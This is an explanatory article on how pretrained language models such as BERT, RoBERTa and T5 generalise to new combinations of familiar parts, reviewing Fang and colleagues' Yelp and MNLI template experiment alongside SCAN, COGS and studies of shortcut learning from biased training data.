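# How pretrained language models handle new combinations of familiar parts, and when shortcuts in biased training data mislead them

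## What it means to test a model on new combinations of familiar parts

Combinational generalisation is the ability of a trained model to answer correctly on unseen items made of parts that each appeared in its training data. Someone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" will understand "jump twice" without being taught it, and a test of combinational generalisation checks whether a language model can do the same. In *Assessing Combinational Generalization of Language Models in Biased Scenarios*, Fang, Fu and colleagues (2022) treat this as part of compositional generalisation, the wider ability to understand or produce new wholes from known parts and rules, including wholes longer or more deeply nested than any in training. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) examines how features of the training data affect this wider ability in Transformers, the neural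 network design behind almost all current language models. Such generalisation is hard to measure because a model can reach right answers by a wrong rule.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the ordinary test

A pretrained language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text in a large corpus and then adapt to a task. In the first stage, pretraining, the network predicts the next word or a hidden one, and the training procedure adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. This stage needs no human labels because the text itself contains the answers. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task, such as film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative". BERT and RoBERTa, two models from the late 2010s that recur in the experiments, were adapted to their tasks by fine-tuning. Later, larger models often work from instructions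 or a few examples in the prompt, without task-specific fine-tuning.

For decades, researchers split their examples at random, trained a model on one portion and tested it on the other, as Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022). By 2019, models had matched or passed human scores on a range of such tests. Many studies then found that models with top scores failed on examples that differed systematically from the training data.

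Testing a model on a random split of a dataset measures how well it will do on more of the same kind of data. It cannot show which rule the model follows, because any accidental pattern in the training portion also appears in the test portion. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use their position and not their shape.

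### Three kinds of test item

To test a model on new combinations, a tester has to control what the training data contain. Google's *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020), a post announcing a dataset of questions about films, distinguishes atoms (words and sentence patterns) from compounds (combinations of atoms). By its account, a good test keeps the atoms about as frequent as in training but changes the compounds.

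Suppose the training questions ask who directed *Inception* and *Goldfinger*, and who produced various other films, but never who produced those two. An in-distribution test (ID) uses new items that combine parts in the same ways as the training data, such as "Did Greta Gerwig direct *Inception*?" A recombination test (COOD) uses items whose parts all appeared in training but never in that combination, such as "Who produced *Inception*?" An unseen-part test (OOD) uses items with at least one part that never appeared in training, such as "Who edited *Inception*?" if no training question contained "edited".

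The abbreviations come from Fang and colleagues, who use COOD for "combinational out-of-distribution". Other authors use "out-of-distribution" for any test data that differ in kind from the training data, including recombinations, so OOD can mean different things in different papers. The narrower usage is useful because failure on an unseen part is weak evidence about recombination. The training data may give no basis for the right answer.

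Recombination tests and unseen-part tests both involve a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the test data. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) states the reasoning behind such tests: if a model has learned a skill, and not just the patterns of one set of inputs, it should stay accurate when the inputs change but the skill stays the same. One of its tests used binary search trees, which store sorted data in a branching structure, and varied how lopsided the trees were. A model fine-tuned on composed tasks stayed robust and beat the base model at every setting.

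All of these definitions depend on knowing what was in the training data. McCurdy, Soulos and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Compositional Behavior in Neural Models*, surveyed researchers and found broad acceptance of a definition that leaves this out. Under that definition, a model behaves compositionally if, whenever it gives correct outputs for the parts of an input, alone or in other combinations, it also gives a correct output for the whole. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, object that nobody can judge recombination without knowing which parts the model was trained on and in what contexts. The objection seems right, but this information is hard to get for pretrained models. *CompoST* (2025), a benchmark for question interpretation, notes that the pretraining data of many models are private, and that even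 public collections are so large that it is hard to check them for anything beyond exact matches. A combination missing from the fine-tuning data may well have appeared in the pretraining data. Earlier contact with parts or combinations that a test treats as new is called exposure.

### How SCAN and COGS withhold a combination

Such tests grew out of an argument about the human mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted neural networks with theories in which thoughts have a sentence-like structure. Their central observation was that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity and argued that it requires mental representations with parts that can change places. For three decades, researchers disputed whether neural networks could show the same behaviour without such built-in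 structure, and results were mixed.

Lake and Baroni (2017) reopened the question in *Generalization without Systematicity* with a dataset called SCAN. Its inputs are commands in a toy English of 13 words, and its outputs are sequences of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn followed by a jump. The grammar generates 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. Transformers have since largely replaced these networks. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right.

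They then trained the networks on "jump" only as a command on its own, alongside simple and complex commands for the other actions, such as "walk opposite left and run twice". The lone "jump" made up about a tenth of all training presentations, so the word was not rare. The test consisted of complex commands containing "jump", such as "jump twice". The best network on this test got 1.2% of them right. The network that had done best across all the experiments got 0.08% right, despite getting more than 99.5% of its training commands right.

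The result was quite different in a companion experiment, where "turn left" was the command that appeared only alone. The best network got 90.3% of the complex commands right. Lake and Baroni's explanation is that the left-turn action still occurred throughout the training outputs, since "walk left" also begins with a left turn, whereas the jump action occurred only with the bare word "jump". A part can therefore be familiar in one respect and almost new in another. In follow-up work with João Loula, summarised in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake and Baroni tested networks on new arrangements of words that had already appeared in combination during training, such as "jump around right". The networks behaved considerably more systematically on these items, though the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned to compose.

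*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) applies the same idea to sentences closer to ordinary English, which models must translate into logical formulas that record who did what to whom. The word "hedgehog" appears in only one training sentence, as the subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake". The test then uses it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". The training data include many other nouns in both roles, which is evidence that nouns can switch. Kim and Linzen trained Transformers and recurrent networks from scratch, without pretraining. Average accuracy was 96–99% on the in-distribution test and 16–35% on the test of new combinations and structures. The second test mixes cases of very different difficulty. Some of its sentences nest clauses or phrases three to twelve deep, while the training data stop at two. These sentences test compositional generalisation in the wide sense rather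 than the recombination of parts.

Vegner and colleagues judge how new a combination is with a scale that the philosopher Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A system with weak systematicity can handle new sentences as long as every word appears in a position it occupied in training. A system with strong systematicity can also handle words in new positions. SCAN's random split probably needs only weak systematicity, while the "jump" split is meant to test the strong kind and the hedgehog sentences require it. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, and Vegner and colleagues cite it for the point that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores on SCAN. A high score on a recombination test seldom rules out every wrong rule, though it does rule out some.

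### Dataset bias, shortcuts and overfitting

Wrong rules often come from how people build a dataset. Dataset bias is a regularity that comes from how people collected or built the examples and predicts the label without being part of the task. A well-known case is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In two popular datasets for this task, negation words were associated with the label "contradiction", so a model could often answer correctly from the second sentence alone.

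A shortcut is a rule that fits the training data by using such a regularity and fails when the regularity is absent. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of image classifiers that recognise cows on grassland but miss them on a beach because they relied on the grass. *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (2024) gives two conditions for a shortcut: some feature of the input predicts the label in the training data, and that link changes under a relevant distribution shift. A counterexample is a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach.

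Overfitting, unlike learning a shortcut, means fitting the training examples so closely that accuracy on new data falls. For example, a model might memorise that a review mentioning a broken seat was negative, then mark down every review that mentions a seat. A random split usually exposes overfitting because such coincidences don't recur in the test portion, but it doesn't expose a shortcut, because the pattern behind the shortcut appears there too.

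### Why training accuracy leaves the rule open

*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, a lecture by He He (2022), illustrates the problem with six film reviews. The three positive reviews end in an exclamation mark, and the three negative ones do not. A model could classify all six correctly by checking either for the exclamation mark or for whether the review recommends the film. These two rules give different answers for "Complete waste of two hours of my time!", and the six reviews don't determine which rule the model should follow.

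Let *f* be the intended rule and *g* a shortcut, and suppose that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every training item *x*. Then *f* and *g* have the same training accuracy, and adding more examples on which they agree does not help tell them apart. They also score alike on an in-distribution test to the extent that they agree on its items. Only an item on which *f* and *g* differ can separate them, and a recombination test deliberately produces such items. Fang and colleagues built this situation into two standard datasets, one of Yelp reviews and one of inference problems.

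How a model handles the items the labels leave undecided then depends on the network's design, its starting weights, the order of the examples and what it learned in pretraining. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of brackets. Checking whether opening and closing brackets were equal in number gave the right label for every training string, and so did checking whether they nested properly. All 270 models reached at least 99% on new strings of the same sort. On strings that balance in number but do not nest, such as ")(", some models followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a few judged by the first symbol alone. Single-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while deeper ones learned either rule, depending partly on the random starting point.

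Pretraining does not remove the ambiguity. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same inference dataset, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifying layer. Accuracy on test examples from the same distribution as the training data stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on sentence pairs with subject and object exchanged, where the model has to recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

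D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on in-distribution data. They distinguish this case, where the intended rule and a shortcut score the same, from cases where the shortcut scores better. Their example of the latter is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information from the doctors' judgement that the image might lack, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse on the in-distribution test.

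Researchers disagree about which rule a pretrained language model tends to learn, and why. Some argue that pretraining and enough data produce real recombination, drawing on results such as those in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (2022). Kim, Linzen and Smolensky argue in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (2022) that apparent success comes from earlier exposure, and others also point to repeated patterns in the data. A third view is that biased data make the shortcut the easier rule to learn. *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* lists this ease of learning among the defining traits of shortcuts.

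## An experiment with a shortcut built into the training data

Fang and colleagues built a task in which a model can fit every training example while ignoring part of the input. They took texts that already belonged to one of three classes and added a short sentence, which they call a template, to the end of each. The model has to judge whether the template fits the text's class, and the label is 0 if it does and 1 if it does not. For Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the templates were "It is great" for the positive class, "It is okay" for neutral and "It is terrible" for negative. A positive review followed by "It is great" has the label 0, and the same review followed by "It is terrible" has the label 1.

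The second dataset was MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Its classes are entailment, neutral and contradiction, and the templates name them, as in "It is entailment". McCoy and colleagues reproduce one contradictory pair, "You outwitted me" and "You have never outwitted me". The pair has the label 0 when it ends with "It is contradiction" and 1 when it ends with "It is entailment". A model therefore has to work out how the two sentences relate and then compare the result with the template.

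### The grid of texts and templates

Three classes of text and three templates give nine combinations, and the training data contain only four of them. The grid below shows the correct label for each combination on Yelp. The MNLI grid has the same layout, with entailment in place of positive and contradiction in place of negative.

| Text class | "It is great" | "It is terrible" | "It is okay" |
|---|---|---|---|
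| Positive | Training: 0 | COOD: 1 | OOD: 1 |
| Negative | COOD: 1 | Training: 0 | OOD: 1 |
| Neutral | Training: 1 | Training: 1 | OOD: 0 |

In the two COOD cells, the text class and the template both occur in training, but never together. In the three OOD cells, the template "It is okay" is missing from the fine-tuning data. The in-distribution test uses new texts in the four training cells.

To fill the training cells, the researchers chose *K* texts from each class. They paired each positive text with "It is great" and each negative text with "It is terrible", which gave 2*K* examples with the label 0. They used each neutral text twice, once with each template, which gave 2*K* examples with the label 1. The main experiment used *K* = 2,000, for a total of 8,000 training examples.

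The neutral class makes the design possible. If all the texts were positive or negative, the model could only be shown a mismatch by using the combinations that must be withheld for the test. Neutral texts provide mismatches while leaving those combinations unseen.

### Working the grid by hand

The intended rule is to answer 0 if the text and template match. This matching rule gives the right answer in all nine cells.

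A simpler rule also fits the training data: answer 0 unless the text is neutral. This text-only rule correctly answers 0 for a positive review with "It is great" and for a negative review with "It is terrible", and 1 for a neutral review with either template. The training data contain no counterexample to it, however large *K* is.

Outside the training cells, the text-only rule is always wrong. It predicts 0 for positive and negative reviews, but the correct label is 1 when a positive review is paired with "It is terrible", a negative review with "It is great", or either with "It is okay". For a neutral review with "It is okay", it predicts 1, but the correct label is 0 because text and template agree. A model that followed the rule perfectly would score 100% on the in-distribution test and 0% on the other two tests.

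The template provides no comparable shortcut. "It is great" appears with *K* positive texts with the label 0 and *K* neutral texts with the label 1, so the template alone does not predict the label, and the same is true of "It is terrible".

Because there are two labels, a model that could only guess on the new combinations should score about 50%. A score of 15% suggests that the model is systematically applying a rule that is wrong for these items, since reversing all its answers would raise the score to 85%.

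High COOD scores need more careful interpretation because the correct label in both COOD cells is 1, so a model that always answered 1 would score perfectly on them. Scores on the positive and negative training cells help rule out this explanation, because the correct label there is 0.

### The scores of BERT and RoBERTa

Fang and colleagues tested the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Both models are encoders, networks that turn a whole input into vectors (lists of numbers) and do not generate text. RoBERTa has essentially the same design as BERT, but its developers pretrained it for longer and on about ten times as much text. For each input, the encoder produces a summary vector *h*. A final layer computes one score for each label, *w*₀·*h* and *w*₁·*h*, and converts the two scores into probabilities. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder and the final layer together to make the correct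 label more probable.

A learner that only adds a score for the text to a score for the template cannot get both COOD cells right. The final layer therefore cannot match the text to the template unless the encoder has already related the two.

The tables give accuracy in percent for *K* = 2,000. The in-distribution column is the plain average of the four training cells.

| Yelp | In-distribution | COOD: positive + "terrible" | COOD: negative + "great" | OOD: positive + "okay" | OOD: negative + "okay" | OOD: neutral + "okay" |
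|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.5 | 81.6 | 70.5 | 20.4 | 23.8 | 12.5 |
| BERT-large | 88.0 | 81.2 | 83.6 | 25.4 | 29.7 | 7.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.2 | 77.3 | 75.4 | 24.7 | 24.4 | 5.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.0 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 33.2 | 30.4 | 12.3 |

| MNLI | In-distribution | COOD: entailment + "contradiction" | COOD: contradiction + "entailment" | OOD: entailment + "neutral" | OOD: contradiction + "neutral" | OOD: neutral + "neutral" |
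|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 73.7 | 15.3 | 26.9 | 11.2 | 18.8 | 27.7 |
| BERT-large | 78.5 | 12.9 | 16.9 | 8.1 | 14.0 | 32.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 83.0 | 35.6 | 23.9 | 14.5 | 13.3 | 31.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 87.8 | 46.0 | 38.2 | 26.3 | 28.5 | 37.8 |

On Yelp, all four models got 71% to 84% of the items right in each COOD cell. On MNLI, they got only 13% to 46% right in each COOD cell. OOD accuracy was low on both datasets, between 5% and 38%. In-distribution accuracy barely reflected the gap in COOD accuracy between the datasets. RoBERTa-large scored 89% on Yelp and 88% on MNLI in distribution, but its average COOD accuracy was 83% and 42%, respectively.

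### Which rule explains the scores

Neither the matching rule nor the text-only rule explains the results in both tables. The Yelp models did better on the COOD cells than the text-only rule would, and worse on the OOD cells than the matching rule would. A mixed rule fits better, in which the model matches the text against the template if the template is one of the two familiar ones, and otherwise uses the text alone.

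Another candidate is the memorised-pairs rule, which is to memorise the two matching pairs from training and answer 1 to everything else. It gives the same answers as the matching rule for the familiar templates, so the two rules differ only in the "It is okay" column. The table shows the accuracy each rule would have if the model always identified a text's class correctly.

| Rule | Training cells | COOD cells | Positive or negative + "okay" | Neutral + "okay" |
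|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Text-only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Memorised pairs, otherwise 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Mixed | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The Yelp scores come closest to testing the mixed rule. If the models had memorised the matching pairs and answered 1 to everything else, they should have done very well on positive and negative reviews with "It is okay", but they scored only 20% to 33%. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude that the models could rely only on their learned bias for the OOD items.

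The Yelp models did not apply the matching rule consistently, even to familiar templates. BERT-base got 90.4% of positive reviews with "It is great" right, so if it was following the matching rule, it misjudged at most 9.6% of positive reviews. With "It is terrible", the rule gives a wrong answer for a positive review only if the model mistakes the review for a negative one, because the answer is still 1 if it mistakes it for a neutral one. A model that applied the rule consistently should therefore have scored at least 90.4% on the COOD cell too, but BERT-base scored 81.6%. The same calculation for all four models and both COOD cells gives shortfalls of 5 to 21 percentage points. The shortcut probably still had some influence on Yelp, even though the average scores look like a success.

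On MNLI, the two BERT models' results were close to what the text-only rule predicts. BERT-large answered 0 for 92.9% of entailment pairs when the template was "It is entailment". If it ignored the template, it would answer 0 equally often with the other two templates and score 7.1% on each. It scored 12.9% and 8.1%. For contradiction pairs, the same reasoning predicts 14.5%, and the scores were 16.9% and 14.0%. For neutral pairs with "It is neutral", the predicted score is about 32%, and the actual score was 32.1%. The predictions are nearly as accurate for BERT-base.

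RoBERTa-large is harder to describe because the text-only rule predicts 7.8% and 11.7% for its two MNLI COOD cells, far below the actual 46.0% and 38.2%. The model may have matched text and template on some pairs and used the shortcut on others, or both rules may have affected its output on every pair, with neither answer strongly favored. Average scores per cell cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

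### Label names without meaning

A pretrained model already associates "great" with positive sentiment. So the Yelp models might have solved the COOD items by detecting that "It is terrible" doesn't fit an enthusiastic review, without learning from the training labels which template goes with which class.

Fang and colleagues repeated the Yelp experiment on RoBERTa-base with other label names to see how much the wording mattered. COOD accuracy was 78.1% with "cat", "bird" and "dog" in place of "great", "okay" and "terrible", compared with 76.1% for the original words. It was 76.3% with "train", "flight" and "car", and 75.5% when they shuffled the original words so that "terrible" stood for positive reviews. Changing the rest of the template, for example to "The sentence is great", had no larger effect.

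These results suggest that the matching did not depend on the meaning of the label words. Nothing in pretraining links "cat" to good restaurants. If the matching had depended on such links, the model should have fallen back on the text-only rule when given arbitrary names, and its COOD accuracy should have dropped far below 50%. Shuffled names should have lowered accuracy even more, because the ordinary meaning of "terrible" then conflicts with the correct answer. RoBERTa-base must have learned which word went with which class during fine-tuning and then applied this to combinations it had not seen.

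The OOD scores support the same conclusion. Accuracy was 17.3% with the original names and 19.4% with "cat", "bird" and "dog", so the familiar meanings of the words gave no visible help. A model that relied on those meanings could have recognised that "It is okay" suits a lukewarm review, even without a training example.

The paper is inconsistent about the order of the names. The table heading gives the order as positive, neutral and negative, while the caption puts the unseen class last. This doesn't affect the argument about arbitrary names, and the shuffled list assigns "terrible" to the positive class either way. A more serious limitation is that the test covers only one model and only Yelp. It also doesn't show how much pretraining helped the models sort the reviews themselves into positive, neutral and negative.

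Recent models can also attach arbitrary words to categories they already represent. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, fine-tuned eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion weights on invented facts that followed a hidden pattern. For example, places in Europe might have the emblem "crab" and places in Asia "zebra", but the researchers never told the models that the emblem depended on the continent. They then asked the models for the emblems of places left out of training.

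Every model learned its training items perfectly, but success on the new items varied widely across the 70 relations. Success was highest where a linear classifier could identify the underlying category from the model's internal vectors before fine-tuning. This finding was essentially unchanged when the animal names were replaced with words from thirteen other categories. The experiment supports the result with "cat", "bird" and "dog", but it does not repeat the harder part of the grid because it contains no competing shortcut.

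### Model size, amount of data and length of training

Fang and colleagues report that larger models did better on COOD items. This holds for RoBERTa on both datasets and for BERT's average on Yelp. On MNLI, however, BERT-large scored below BERT-base in both COOD cells (12.9% against 15.3%, and 16.9% against 26.9%). The text-only rule explains how this can happen. A model that follows it gets more COOD items wrong as it gets better at judging the text, and BERT-large was better than BERT-base at recognising entailment and contradiction.

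Some of the apparent effect of model size could also come from a difference in training. The researchers used batches of 32 examples for the base models and 8 for the large ones, with the same learning rate. One pass through 8,000 examples therefore updates a base model's weights 250 times and a large model's 1,000 times.

To study the effect of the amount of data, they trained both RoBERTa models with different values of *K*. On both datasets, accuracy on the in-distribution and COOD tests rose with *K*. It rose more on the COOD test, so the gap between the two narrowed. OOD accuracy stayed low. Since a larger *K* adds no counterexamples, the improvement must come from how these networks learn from a larger sample, or from the additional weight updates if the number of passes over the data stayed the same.

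In a last experiment, the researchers tracked BERT-base and RoBERTa-base as they trained on Yelp, with *K* = 3,000, for more epochs (passes through the training data). In-distribution and COOD accuracy peaked at nearly the same epoch and then fell, with COOD accuracy falling more steeply. The researchers conclude that overfitting makes models rely more on shortcuts, though other experiments on long training provide conflicting evidence.

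OOD accuracy could also fall with further epochs, and Fang and colleagues suggest that knowledge from pretraining still helps at the start. A simpler possibility is that the classifier starts fine-tuning close to guessing, which scores about 50% on the OOD cells. Its OOD accuracy should then drop well below 50% as it learns to answer from the text, whether or not pretraining helped at first.

### How much weight the results can bear

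In their abstract, Fang and colleagues limit the main conclusion to "specific tasks and with sufficient data". This fits the results in the tables better than the paper's general conclusion that pretrained language models exhibit combinational generalisation. The evidence comes from two English datasets and two families of small encoders, released in 2018 and 2019. The researchers also excluded inputs longer than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the Yelp results cover only short reviews.

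To explain the failure on MNLI, they conjecture that models succeed on COOD items if they can infer the label directly from the meaning of fragments of the input. A phrase such as "cold soup" can indicate that a review is negative, while entailment depends on how two sentences relate. They also mention the amount of data as a possible factor. The experiment does not test the conjecture about fragments, since the two datasets differ in many other ways, including how accurately the models classify the texts in the first place.

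The paper gives one accuracy figure per cell and doesn't report the number of runs or how much their results varied. This omission matters because repeated runs can differ greatly on test data that differs from the training data, as McCoy and colleagues found with their 100 copies of BERT.

More recent studies still find that results vary between training runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, on standard language tasks. On the task where results varied most, accuracy had a standard deviation of about four percentage points (a variance of 18.2). In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), 2 of 24 training runs settled on a solution that did not generalize to new combinations of familiar parts, even though training error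 was low and the answers were confident. Both were among the runs with less supervision.

The contrast between Yelp and MNLI probably holds despite this uncertainty. It appears in all four models, and the lowest COOD score on Yelp (70.5%) is well above the highest on MNLI (46.0%). Smaller differences are less reliable, including the two-point advantage of "cat", "bird" and "dog" over the original label names. The argument about label names requires only that performance not collapse when the names are replaced, and it did not collapse with three different replacements.

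### Related tests on other models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of this grid on newer models, though several later experiments share parts of its design.

The closest experiment is by Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*. They grouped the examples in existing datasets by label and by a second attribute that correlates with the label, then removed one combination from the training data but kept it in the test data. On MNLI, a pretrained model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 7.5% on its worst combination, averaged over three seeds and over the choice of removed combination. It scored 68.0% when no combination was removed. Guessing among MNLI's three labels would score about 33%, so the model was again systematically wrong. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the same procedure lowered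 the worst score only from 61.0% to 55.9%. The harm from a missing combination evidently depends a good deal on the dataset.

The paper by Mahajan and colleagues also supplies a mathematical reason for separating COOD from OOD items. Write each combination as a vector with a 1 for its text class, a 1 for its template and zeros elsewhere. Under certain assumptions about the data, a classifier trained to identify both attributes can recognise a missing combination if its vector is a weighted sum of training vectors, with weights that add up to one. Applied to the Yelp grid, this gives:

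(positive, "terrible") = (positive, "great") − (neutral, "great") + (neutral, "terrible")

All three combinations on the right occur in training, and a similar sum yields the other COOD cell. No sum of training vectors can produce "okay", because its entry is zero in all of them. So a learner could in principle recover the COOD cells, but not the OOD cells, from the fine-tuning data alone. However, the theorem assumes that the learner receives labels for both attributes. BERT and RoBERTa received only a label of 0 or 1 and had to discover the text classes and their link to the templates.

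In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), each input joins two beer reviews that have the same rating, one about taste in the mouth and one about aroma. The model has to predict the rating of the first review, but because the ratings match, it can use the aroma review as a shortcut. As in the Yelp grid, one part of a two-part input can mislead the model. But here the correct answer depends only on the other part, so the model does not have to combine the two.

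The larger model GPT-3 showed a similar contrast between sentiment and inference. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave it 16 labelled examples in the prompt without changing its weights. Two rules fitted the examples equally well. In one case, the examples were positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, so the labels could stand for sentiment or topic. The test items were ones for which the two rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

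Two versions of GPT-3 generally followed sentiment, but they differed on MNLI. The original tended to follow superficial features such as shared words, while the version with additional training on instructions followed entailment. Si and colleagues suggest that the instruction training may have included similar tasks. They ran these tests in January 2023 on models that developers have since replaced. Their MNLI items required comparing two sentences, but not checking the result against a template.

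## The view that pretraining and enough data produce recombination

In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, COOD accuracy rose with the number of training texts and, in most comparisons, with model size. Some researchers think this pattern is general. They argue that standard neural networks can learn to recombine familiar parts, and that failures mostly result from too little data, too small a network or a lack of suitable features. A feature is a property of the input, such as being a verb or expressing approval, that the network's internal vectors encode in a form later layers can use. Predicting text well requires many features, so a pretrained model already has many before fine-tuning starts. It then only has to learn from the task data which ones matter for the labels.

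If this is right, pretraining should raise accuracy on recombination tests even when the fine-tuning data stay the same.

### Pretraining on English, other languages, code and proteins

Orhan (2021) tested this on SCAN and COGS in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*. For each dataset, Orhan fine-tuned pretrained models and trained networks of the same design from scratch. Most of the models shared the design of T5, a Transformer from Google that takes and produces text. The SCAN tests covered seven ways of splitting the commands, including the "jump" split. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct, averaged over at least three runs.

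| Pretraining data | Weights | SCAN, mean of seven splits | SCAN, "jump" split | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (translation design) | 74 million | 59.4 | 2.9 | 62.7 |
| German–French translation | 74 million | 70.6 | 62.7 | 83.4 |
| None (T5 design) | 220 million | 43.3 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| Mainly English text | 220 million | 65.2 | 93.6 | 83.3 |
| 101 languages, under 5% English | 220 million | 56.1 | 9.7 | 83.4 |
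| Mainly program code | 220 million | 66.4 | 5.2 | 82.6 |
| Protein sequences | 220 million | 32.5 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| None (T5 design) | 3 billion | 3.3 | 0.0 | 15.5 |
| Mainly English text | 3 billion | 76.3 | 96.1 | 84.1 |
| 101 languages, under 5% English | 3 billion | 74.7 | 40.0 | 84.6 |
| Protein sequences | 3 billion | 28.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Pretraining on English raised the smaller T5's accuracy by 22 percentage points on SCAN and 51 on COGS. Pretraining on only German and French raised it by 11 points on SCAN and 21 on COGS, even though both tests are in English. Pretraining on code helped about as much as pretraining on English.

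The 51-point gain is partly due to a weak baseline. Without pretraining, the T5 design scored only 32.3% on COGS, while the smaller translation design reached 62.7%. Large networks are hard to train from scratch on such small datasets. The three-billion-weight network did far worse than the smaller one without pretraining, but better than it with English pretraining.

The averages also don't show how the benefits differed between pretraining corpora. The code model matched English T5 on SCAN overall but got only 5.2% on "jump", where English T5 got 93.6%. Its gains came largely from other splits, such as commands with "around right", where it scored 62.1% and the same design without pretraining scored 18.1%. An earlier explanation was that pretraining helps models learn which words can replace each other. This fits English T5's success on "jump", but it doesn't easily explain why a German–French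 model got 62.7% on that split.

Pretraining on protein data lowered accuracy in three of four comparisons. The exception was the larger model on SCAN, which had barely learned the task without pretraining. Orhan concludes that the pretraining data must resemble the task in some way. However, the protein models also had to learn new vectors for all their input words during fine-tuning, which may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

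Comparing existing models cannot isolate the effect of training on code, because the models also differ in other ways. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, therefore pretrained their own models, with 374 million weights, on mixtures of English and code. In one series, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens and varied the share of code from zero to 90%. In another, they kept the amount of English fixed and added code. More code improved results on arithmetic and on recombination tests with formal output, such as the logical formulas in COGS, but it could harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world.

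In Orhan's experiment, all the models pretrained on language or code scored between 82% and 85% on COGS, whatever their size. *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization* (2021) suggests why they scored no higher. T5 was almost perfect on familiar words in new roles, such as "hedgehog" used as an object. But every model in that study, including T5, scored zero when a phrase such as "on the mat", which had modified only objects in training, modified a subject. In the training formulas, the symbols for who did what always came before the preposition, and the models had learned this order as a rule, a shortcut that pretraining did not remove.

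### Changing the training commands in SCAN

A network may also fail because its task data do little to favor learning a general rule. In the original "jump" split, only three action words appear in longer commands. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, added more action words that followed the same grammar, such as "swim" and "clap". They removed other examples to keep the training set from growing beyond its original 13,200 commands. "Jump" still appeared only once, on its own, and they did not change the test.

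Accuracy rose with the number of different action words in the training data and eventually became almost perfect, for both Transformers and recurrent networks. None of these networks was pretrained on ordinary text. With enough different action words, the networks needed only 2,000 training examples to reach high accuracy. The earlier near-zero scores were therefore due to the training commands as well as the networks.

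Each new word had to appear in several longer commands. In one skewed training set, a tenth of the action words appeared in 500 such commands each, 30% in ten, and the rest in only one. Networks trained on it struggled with "jump". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), the follow-up study by Loula, Baroni and Lake, had already found a milder version of the effect. A network that had never seen an action word with "around right" did very badly on such commands, but after training on "look around right", it generalised almost perfectly to other action words.

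Patel and colleagues' result is strong evidence that standard networks can recombine parts without a special design. It gives less support to the idea that more data is enough on its own, because the improvement came from making the data more varied, not from enlarging the training set. Larger networks tended to overfit and do worse on "jump", though less so when the training set contained many action words.

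### Why an existing feature is cheaper than a new one

In the proposed mechanism, fine-tuning needs fewer examples and smaller weight changes to use a feature that is already easy to read than to build a new one. Suppose a network represents each word as a vector *v*, and pretraining has produced a direction *u* such that *u*·*v* is positive for action verbs and negative for other words. To learn "twice", the network only has to connect the operation "repeat the action" to this direction. Examples with "walk" and "run" may be enough, and the rule then covers "jump" because *u*·*v* is positive for "jump" too. Without such a direction, training has to create one, and it may fit the examples sooner by learning separate rules for "walk" and "run".

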